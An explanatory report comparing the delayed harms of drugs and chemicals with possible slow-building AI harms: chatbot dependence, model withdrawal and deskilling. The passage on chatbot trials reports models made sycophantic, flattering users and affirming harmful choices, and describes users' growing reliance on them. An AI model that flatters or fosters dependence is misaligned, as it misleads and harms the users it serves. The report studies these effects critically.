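# AI harms that are delayed in the way drug and chemical harms are

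## How can a drug or chemical harm people long after it passes its tests?

Delayed harm is harm that appears long after the exposure that caused it. Doctors and environmental scientists have recorded many cases, including a hormone that caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it, and industrial gases that thinned the ozone layer for more than two decades before anyone observed the loss. Artificial intelligence (AI) may also cause delayed harm. Companies test AI systems before release, but usually for far less time than people then spend using them, and some of the suspected harms develop slowly. Users may come to depend on a system or lose skills they have stopped practicing, and developers may train later systems on the faulty outputs of earlier ones. Few researchers have compared these harms with those of drugs and chemicals in any detail. This section starts with drugs and chemicals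 because scientists have had decades to trace their harms.

A harm's latency is the time between first exposure and the harm's appearance. The test horizon is the span of time or number of steps that a test, trial or proof covers. If the latency is longer than the test horizon, the test ends before the harm appears, and the substance passes. A four-week trial would miss a harm that takes longer than four weeks to appear, even with a million participants.

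During the latency, however, a quantity called the burden builds up unseen, such as drug in tissue or lost practice in a worker. Separating the burden from the harm is useful because a tester who knows what to look for can sometimes measure the burden while everyone still feels well. Most of the well-known cases involve one or more of four ways that burdens build and reach people.

### Cumulative exposure

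Cumulative harm depends on total exposure over time rather than on any single dose. The chemotherapy drug doxorubicin is a thoroughly documented case. According to *Cardiovascular Toxicities from Systemic Breast Cancer Therapy*, an infusion can temporarily disturb the heartbeat, but such acute effects are fairly uncommon and normally pass once treatment stops. Chronic heart damage, however, grows with the total dose and does not reverse. It usually appears within a year of treatment, though in some patients it has taken ten years or more.

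Oncologists measure doxorubicin in milligrams per square meter of the patient's body surface (mg/m²) and keep a running total. Two studies give the share of patients with heart failure at different lifetime totals:

| Lifetime dose (mg/m²) | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 3% |
| 500 | 16% | not given |
| 550 | 26% | 7% |
| 700 | 48% | 18% |

*Mitochondrial-Targeted Therapy for Doxorubicin-Induced Cardiotoxicity* cites the higher figures from a retrospective study. *Doxorubicin‐induced heart failure in cancer patients*, an analysis of Korean insurance records, cites the lower ones from previous work. At 550 mg/m², the higher figure is nearly four times the lower. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in who was counted as ill, since the Korean researchers warn that counts may be too low if they leave out patients with heart damage but no symptoms.

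In all the studies, however, the risk rises much faster than the dose. Between 400 and 700 mg/m², the dose rises by three-quarters, while the risk rises sixfold on the lower figures and almost tenfold on the higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient receives 50 mg/m² at each course. The total reaches 400 mg/m² at the eighth course and 700 at the fourteenth, even though every infusion has the same contents. A trial that gave each patient four courses would have stopped at 200, well below any dose in the table.

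Doctors have responded by limiting the total dose a patient receives, with a recommended lifetime maximum of 400 to 450 mg/m². They use the total dose as a proxy for damage to heart muscle, some of which can be detected directly. Biopsies from treated patients have shown changes inside the muscle cells, and some patients' hearts relax poorly between beats before any symptom appears. These early signs matter because about half of the patients who develop congestive heart failure die within two years.

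Four trials of fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, found no sign of toxicity, according to *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*. *TGN1412* describes a pilot study in which 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks without any sign of liver damage. A longer trial followed in 1993. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* reports that 7 of its 15 patients went into liver failure after 9 to 13 weeks of treatment; five died and two survived with transplants.

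### Later-generation harm

Later-generation harm occurs when a descendant or successor of the test subject is harmed or made harmful. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labor. An estimated two to four million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report that recounts the drug's history.

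In the 1960s doctors found a cluster of women aged 15 to 22 with clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that starts in gland-like cells. The cluster was very unusual because vaginal cancer is rare, mostly strikes women over 50 and commonly starts in a different type of cell. In 1971 Herbst and colleagues linked the cases to DES, a drug the patients' mothers had taken during the first 16 weeks of pregnancy (*Cancer of the vagina*, 2021). The drug left the US market that year, 33 years after doctors began to prescribe it, but other countries used it into the 1980s. About 1 in 750 exposed daughters develops the cancer, typically between the ages of 15 and 31, though at least one case has occurred as late as 55.

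Examining the mothers who took DES could not have revealed a cancer that only their daughters would get. Even a trial that followed the daughters into their thirties would have needed about 2,250 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, because the cancer occurs in only 1 in 750. Doctors noticed the pattern largely because the cancer was so unusual in patients so young. If DES had caused the same number of extra cases of a common cancer of old age, doctors might well have missed them.

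DES is long gone by the time the daughter falls ill, but a change in her tissue remains. About 90 percent of the vaginal tumors occur with adenosis, glandular tissue growing where it normally does not. Doctors can look for such changes, and *Cancer of the vagina* recommends yearly smear tests and close visual inspection for women who know or suspect that their mothers took DES.

Researchers are still working out how long the risk lasts. A 2017 review of 420 cases found a small second peak at age 42. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, used cancer registries to compare women born between 1947 and 1971 (the DES era) with women born earlier, and found that rates of the cancer rose with age in both groups. They grouped women by birth year, not by whether their mothers took DES, so the DES-era group includes many women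 who were never exposed, which dilutes any effect the drug had.

### Persistence

Persistence means that the source of harm remains after its release stops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans, and the most common ones came into wide use in the 1950s. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet-B radiation, which Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) links to skin cancer and other ailments.

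The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would deplete ozone. Joseph Farman and colleagues discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out. By then, people had been damaging the ozone layer for decades. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) estimate that if someone had begun monitoring ozone in 1950 with the equivalent of today's satellites, human-caused loss would have stood out from natural variation in 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. The main cause at that date was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that industry had adopted well before CFCs.

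The answer depends heavily on what the imaginary observer measures. During the 1950s, natural variation in the total amount of ozone in a column of air was at least twice as large as the loss, so an observer who tracked only that total would not have detected the loss. These results come from a simulated atmosphere, but Guan and colleagues checked the simulation against satellite records for the years both cover, and the two agree closely.

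The treaty cut new releases quickly, but the gases already in the air are leaving slowly. They can stay there for decades, Cassella (2026) notes in *NASA Confirms*, and chlorine from ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since its peak around 2000. More of these gases are still entering the air. The banned chemicals persist in old building insulation and in landfills, according to Axios (2025) in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"*.

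If current policies hold, ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level around 2066, nearly 80 years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Recovery should come around 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, and the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats them. They may be too early. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent escapes. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 percent escapes, and find that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. They calculate that, at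 current rates, the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without that delay, their date would be 2066 rather than the WMO's 2040, so the two estimates evidently measure recovery differently.

Observers also can't judge how much ozone-depleting chlorine remains in the atmosphere by the size of a single year's ozone hole. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, although chlorine levels have been falling for a quarter of a century. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold polar winds. The hole's peak size in 2019 was the smallest since 1982, but the 2020 hole was among the largest on record.

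### Slow pathway

A drug or chemical can harm people slowly by setting off a chain of changes in their surroundings. Indian farmers began giving cattle diclofenac, a common painkiller, after its patent expired. Vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure some weeks later, and the number of wild vultures in India fell by more than 95 percent. Researchers identified the cause only in 2004, according to the Vulture Conservation Foundation's *The social costs of Vulture Collapse in India*. India, Nepal, Bangladesh and Pakistan have since banned the drug.

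Vultures had been clearing away dead livestock, and sanitation suffered when they disappeared. Frank and Sudarshan (2024) studied the effect on people in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*. EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, summarizes their findings in *The social costs of keystone species collapse*. Dog populations grew in the districts best suited to vultures, and sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after the veterinary use of diclofenac began. Water quality deteriorated in the affected districts, and deaths from all causes there rose by at least 4.2 percent, averaged over 2000 to 2005. *How loss of India's vultures might have led to half a million deaths*, in The Week, puts the economic damage at about $70 billion a year.

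This kind of estimate cannot rule out every other change that affected the same districts in the same years. Still, the intermediate steps in the proposed causal chain changed in the predicted direction, and mortality rose most in populated areas with carcass dumps on the edge of town, as expected if rotting carcasses were the cause.

To catch the harm, someone would have had to feed treated carcasses to vultures, or count vultures across the country, and then think about what vultures do for people. A longer trial on cattle would have missed it, because the harm was not in the cattle or in the human patients taking the same painkiller.

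### A model of the burden

Some simple arithmetic shows how a burden can grow past the end of a test. The model here is an illustration, not a result from any of the studies above, and its units are arbitrary:

burden next week = (1 − k) × burden now + new exposure

The number k is the fraction of the burden that clears each week. If the burden starts at zero, the weekly exposure is 1 and k is 0.01, then the burden is 1 after one week, 1.99 after two and 2.97 after three. It reaches 50 after about 69 weeks and eventually levels off at 100, because 1 percent of 100 equals the amount that arrives each week.

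If harm begins at a burden of 50, the latency is 69 weeks, and a four-week test ends with the burden at about 4. If k is 0.5 instead, the burden levels off at 2 and reaches 1.9 by the fourth week, so the same test covers nearly the full burden. A tester who does not know k cannot tell from a clean four-week result which case applies.

Raising the dose can save time. At a weekly exposure of 13, the burden passes 50 in the fourth week. Toxicologists do something similar when they give animals far more of a drug than any patient will take. This works only if the animals respond as people do. According to *TGN1412*, researchers gave animals a hundred times the human dose of fialuridine, but none of the animal studies predicted what happened to the patients.

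Each mechanism changes a different part of the equation. In cumulative exposure, k is close to zero. If k is exactly zero, the burden equals total exposure and has no ceiling, so steady use eventually carries it past any threshold. Doxorubicin comes close to this because the chronic damage it does to the heart does not reverse.

In later-generation harm, a child starts with some of the burden already, without having taken the drug, while the parent who took it may never come near the threshold.

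The burden can persist long after exposure stops. If new exposure ends when the burden is 100 and k is 0.01, half the burden remains after 69 weeks, and it takes more than four years to fall to 10. Chlorine over the Antarctic is declining far more slowly. It fell by a third in 26 years, or roughly 1.5 percent a year, a rate that reflects continuing leaks.

Modeling a slow pathway takes several copies of the equation in a chain, where the burden at one stage supplies the exposure at the next. Suppose two stages have the same k, and each week the second takes in one-hundredth of the first's burden. Both level off at 100, but the second takes about 168 weeks to reach 50, compared with 69 for the first. At the end of a four-week test, the second stage's burden is 0.06, which few instruments would detect.

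Real substances often combine these mechanisms. CFCs accumulated for decades, persist now that most production has ended, and harm human skin only indirectly, by depleting the ozone layer. Fialuridine built up in the DNA of liver cells, and more patients fell ill after doctors had stopped giving it. Bans on diclofenac ended most of the exposure in South Asia, but they could not replace the vultures that had already died.

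Assessing a suspected delayed harm requires asking what the burden is, who carries it, and whether it would be visible within the test period, as well as how long the test ran. For doxorubicin, the burden is heart damage and the patient carries it, so a longer trial with heart scans would find it. For DES, the carrier is a daughter who was still in the womb when her mother took the drug. The same questions apply to an AI system. The burden might be a worker's lost practice or errors in the data that later models learn from, and the carrier may never have used the system that passed the test.

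## Does dependence on AI grow with repeated use?

Some people who talk to a chatbot every day come to rely on it for company and feel distress when they lose it. This emotional dependence can be compared with drugs more directly than most suspected harms of AI can. If dependence keeps growing with use, a chatbot could pass a one-month trial and still leave its users badly dependent after a year. If people instead adapt within a few weeks and then change little, a one-month trial would catch most of the effect.

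Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Thirty-three percent had turned to AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used apps designed for companionship.

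### Setting a dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's friendliness the way a pharmacologist varies a dose. Written instructions to "be friendlier" give only loose control, and a user can talk the chatbot out of them. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

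new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, they assembled thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. In one reply the AI sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing personal interest, and in the other it stayed formal and distant. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely.

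The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter the user. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = +1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants encountered in the trial. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore have occurred because the model agreed with users more.

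λ controls the strength of each conversation, while total exposure also depends on how many conversations a person has. In the main trial, the 2,028 participants were to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, each at one of five doses between −1 and +1. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy. A further 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

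The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Any difference between the effects of a month of use and a single session could therefore come from differences between the groups. Comparisons between doses within either study do not have this problem.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can keep wanting something that gives less and less pleasure.

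Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every session by asking participants to rate how likeable and how engaging the model was, each from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking participants each Friday how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

In the first session, relationship-seeking models (those with λ above zero) scored 11 points higher for engagement than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants were tiring of the relationship-seeking models and growing fonder of the others. Over the same period, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all doses. It rose slightly faster with more relationship-seeking models (an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ), and over the month it averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking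 models than with relationship-avoiding ones.

Ratings from a single session can't show this divergence because they record liking when it is highest and wanting before it has developed. A month after a single session, people who had talked to a warm model were no more interested in AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one. After four weeks of daily sessions, the warm models had raised that interest by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues argue that this matters because companies typically train chatbots on preferences that users express in single interactions. Such training rewards warmth when its appeal is greatest.

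The researchers also looked at individual trends and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23 percent of participants, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They express the added risk as a number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to a risk factor for one more person to be affected. This number was 23 for warm (relationship-seeking) models compared with cold (relationship-avoiding) ones, meaning the pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warm models. For warm models combined with emotional topics, compared with cold models and political topics, the number was 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

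"Harm" is a strong word for what the study counted, because its main classification used only the direction of each trend. A small rise in sadness and a small fall in liking were enough to count as harm.

Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. That week, the usual Friday question about sadness referred to a permanent ending, so the jump may reflect that ending more than attachment that grew steadily over the month. Distress also rose among people who talked to the coldest models, so warmth accounts for only part of the rise.

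Attachment peaked at a medium dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and was lower at λ = 1, where the model's displays of emotion may have put people off. A tester who copied toxicologists' shortcut of testing at high doses, by making a chatbot as warm as possible, would therefore underestimate the attachment that a milder one creates. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28, not far below the peak.

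A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection before and after the trial. Compared with relationship-avoiding models, relationship-seeking models changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Intervals this narrow make a large benefit or harm within four weeks unlikely.

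Conversations with warm models briefly lifted people's mood, though less as the month went on. Participants assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had had a single session, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than that they were harmed. The comparison with single-session participants is across the two studies and has the weakness described above.

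### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks or were in a control group that used no chatbot. One version of the chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral and a third challenged the user. The researchers chose topics in which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

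Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The participants did not spend less time with other people.

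The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted, as one would expect if people adjusted quickly and then stopped changing. Of the measures taken after each session, only users' sense that the chatbot understood them increased over time. It increased faster with the sycophantic version, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues found the reverse. In their trial, participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all doses, and fell faster with warmer models. The two teams used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a growing sense of being understood is a weak candidate for a burden that builds up in every chatbot user.

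Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. They found no difference in emotional well-being between users of the three chatbots. In a separate study where participants could choose among all three, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Users are therefore unlikely to limit their own exposure.

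### Evidence against a growing effect

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The updated version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports that these assignments had no significant effect on psychosocial outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

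Evidence on longer use comes mainly from studies that follow people who chose for themselves how much to use a chatbot, so they have the same difficulty. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

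In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that using AI for companionship may make loneliness worse. That interpretation depends on the single question. The result from the broader measure deserves at least as much weight, and it suggests that loneliness leads to chatbot use rather than the other way around.

Posts by users of the companion app Replika are similarly hard to interpret. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar groups. The Replika users wrote more about their relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions often said they had turned to them when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. A comparison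 group can correct for these circumstances only to the extent that they show up in people's posts.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, for an average of 12 months. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, but this doesn't show that use grows. The evidence on growth is mixed. Among the 331 people who returned for the second survey and still used chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But a quarter of everyone who returned had stopped using chatbots, and people who had been on the platform longer were no more likely than newcomers to continue.

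People who still used chatbots heavily after a year reported lower well-being, which Zhang and colleagues linked mainly to spending less time with others in person. The effects were small. They also measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot establish which came first.

After accounting for current use and earlier well-being, the study found no significant direct link between how much people had used chatbots a year before and how they felt now. With doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart, past doses still affect the risk of heart damage after treatment stops. If chatbots did similar damage, past use should be linked to lower well-being even in people who had since cut down.

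This is evidence against a lasting burden, but it is not strong. About half of the original participants had been using the platform for more than a year when the study began, so any harm they had already suffered would have lowered their starting scores and not been counted. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who took the first survey completed the second, and the most intensive users were the most likely to drop out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but could do so only for differences they had measured.

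### When a model is withdrawn

Doctors recognize drug dependence partly by what happens when a patient stops taking the drug. The nearest equivalent for AI is the retirement of a model that people have come to rely on, and the largest case so far is OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

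*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend."

The posts show that some people grieved, but we can't tell from them how many. They came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a public campaign to save a model are not typical of its users and may exaggerate for an audience. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts uses the same hashtag and has the same bias.

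Users of other services have given similar accounts. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users treated the loss as a technical deletion and others as a death, according to research by Jaime Banks that both Wu and Lai discuss. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a socially isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot colder, the user felt rejected and bereaved, despite knowing it was not human, and stopped using it.

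In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI described feeling sad, anxious or incomplete. One asked whether it was healthy to cry because a favorite bot was down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that negative posts in a Character.AI community spiked during service outages, and that some described symptoms of withdrawal.

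The protesters' reaction to losing GPT-4o resembled grief more than drug withdrawal. A person dependent on heroin can usually get relief from methadone, because it acts on the body in a similar way. ChatGPT users had GPT-5 as soon as they lost GPT-4o, but many of the protesters rejected it. They missed a particular companion. The teenagers' anxiety on quitting is more like withdrawal, but posts of this kind rarely show how long the distress lasted or whether heavier users suffered more. A link between distress and total use would be the best evidence that dependence accumulates.

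Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small withdrawal at the end of their trial by telling participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Forty-four percent said goodbye, even though it took extra time for no extra pay. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, although the people in the two studies may have differed in other ways. The researchers took their last measurements that same day, so they could not see whether anyone still missed the model a week later.

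This distress can stay hidden for as long as the model is available. A user who depended on GPT-4o could have felt well for all 451 days it was available. The delay therefore depends more on when the company withdraws the model than on a biological process. A tester could detect the distress sooner by taking the model away partway through a trial and following participants for the next few weeks.

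### Does a burden build up?

In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional harm accumulates over weeks or months, and that tests of single replies are not designed to detect it. The difference between Kirk's first and twentieth sessions confirms their point about the tests. But they classify harms and do not measure one building up. Their clearest example of accumulation is a recommendation system that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide, which is a different kind of exposure from conversation with a chatbot.

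The trials provide little evidence that dependence grows steadily with repeated use. Participants in Kirk's study decided within a week how much they saw the chatbot as a friend or a tool, and their views barely changed afterward. Reliance did grow among those who discussed emotional topics. They scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics in the first week, and 10.1 points higher by the fourth.

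The gap grew by 40 percent between the first week and the fourth. If reliance never cleared, four weeks of equal exposure should have roughly quadrupled it. In the simple burden model from the previous section, these figures imply that about 70 percent of the reliance clears each week and that the gap would level off at just over 10 points, which it had almost reached. But the figures fit equally well with an immediate jump followed by steady growth of about one point a week, and at that rate the gap would exceed 50 points after a year. Four weekly measurements are too few to tell which is right.

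The evidence so far is only a weak match for cumulative drug damage. Most users seem to adapt to chatbots and then level off, but a minority have a dependence that becomes visible only when they lose the chatbot.

Harm could still accumulate more slowly in users' friendships, which may lapse for lack of contact, rather than in their feelings about the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that heavy users spent less time with people in person, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such change over three weeks. Both results could be correct, since friendships can take much longer than three weeks to fade. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different amounts of chatbot use and track their friendships for a year or more.

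## Does handing work to AI erode skill?

A doctor who lets AI find tumors, or a programmer who lets it write code, may become worse at doing the work alone. In a survey of US health-care workers covered by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. The effects of lost practice can stay hidden for as long as the AI keeps working. A beginner who relies on AI may instead never acquire the skill. Many of the experiments measure this failure to learn, although people often cite them as evidence of deskilling.

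### Four effects of AI assistance

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate a person's assisted performance from what they can do alone. Each effect is the difference between two scores at the same point in time.

Suppose a doctor would score 70 if they had never used AI, 80 when first using it, 78 after long use, and 62 if the AI were then taken away. These scores are invented.

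| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | first use minus no use | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | long use minus first use | 78 − 80 = −2 |
| Global | long use minus no use | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Skilling | AI removed after long use minus no use | 62 − 70 = −8 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. It doesn't include the skilling effect, so assisted scores can't measure that effect. A trial that measured only assisted performance would show a gain of 8 points for a doctor who had lost 8 points of unaided skill. A trial that switched the AI on and off between patients could mislead even more. Once the doctor had grown used to the AI, the trial would compare an assisted score of 78 with an unaided score of 62 and show a gain of 16, twice the true benefit.

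No doctor can supply all four scores, because nobody can both use AI for a year and never use it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose a trial that randomly assigns some people to use AI throughout, others never to use it, and the rest to start or stop at staggered times. Comparing people who have just stopped with those who never started gives the skilling effect at that date.

Repeating the comparison at later dates would show whether the loss accumulates. If it does, the skilling effect becomes more negative the longer people have used AI. If people adjust within a few weeks and then stay the same, the effect will be about as large after a month as after a year. But this design needs more participants because it splits them into many small groups.

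Researchers rarely check for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of decision-making with help from AI or other algorithms, and only 51 (19 percent) examined how behavior changes with repeated use or after the help ends. In the median trial, each participant made 28 decisions. AI safety researchers pay even less attention to the problem. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling, though a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms.

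### After a few minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to solve 15 fraction problems. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone attempted the same last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

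The researchers weakened the comparison by excluding anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which probably left stronger participants in the control group.

In a second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues used an unaided pretest to exclude some participants. They also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared, in case the change of screen was itself disruptive. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 percent against 77) but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping (10 percent against 7) was no longer significant.

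A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found significant differences in both accuracy and skipping. People who had lost access to AI answered 76 percent of the questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while people who had not had it answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent. But this experiment was the smallest of the three, and it counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence that people do worse after losing AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more.

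Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the unaided test came immediately after the help ended. The results show an immediate after-effect but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, cannot show whether it lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. Some of the gap may come from missed practice rather than lost skill, because the control group had just worked through a dozen problems unaided while many people in the AI group had copied answers.

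*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to simulated AI, then alone again. Between the first and last phases, those without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, while those who could easily get AI help improved by 1.32. The people with easy access to AI had learned less, but they had not become worse than when they started. The difference was only marginally significant, and it came from speed, since accuracy at the end was about the same in every group.

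The same problem of missed learning appears in professional work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz about the library and did not finish significantly faster. But the engineers were new to the library, so the quiz could not measure the loss of a skill they already had.

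### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose an existing skill comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The system ran only on randomly chosen days. The study compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage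 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and had been practicing for 27.6 years on average. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But nobody had randomly assigned the clinics to adopt AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

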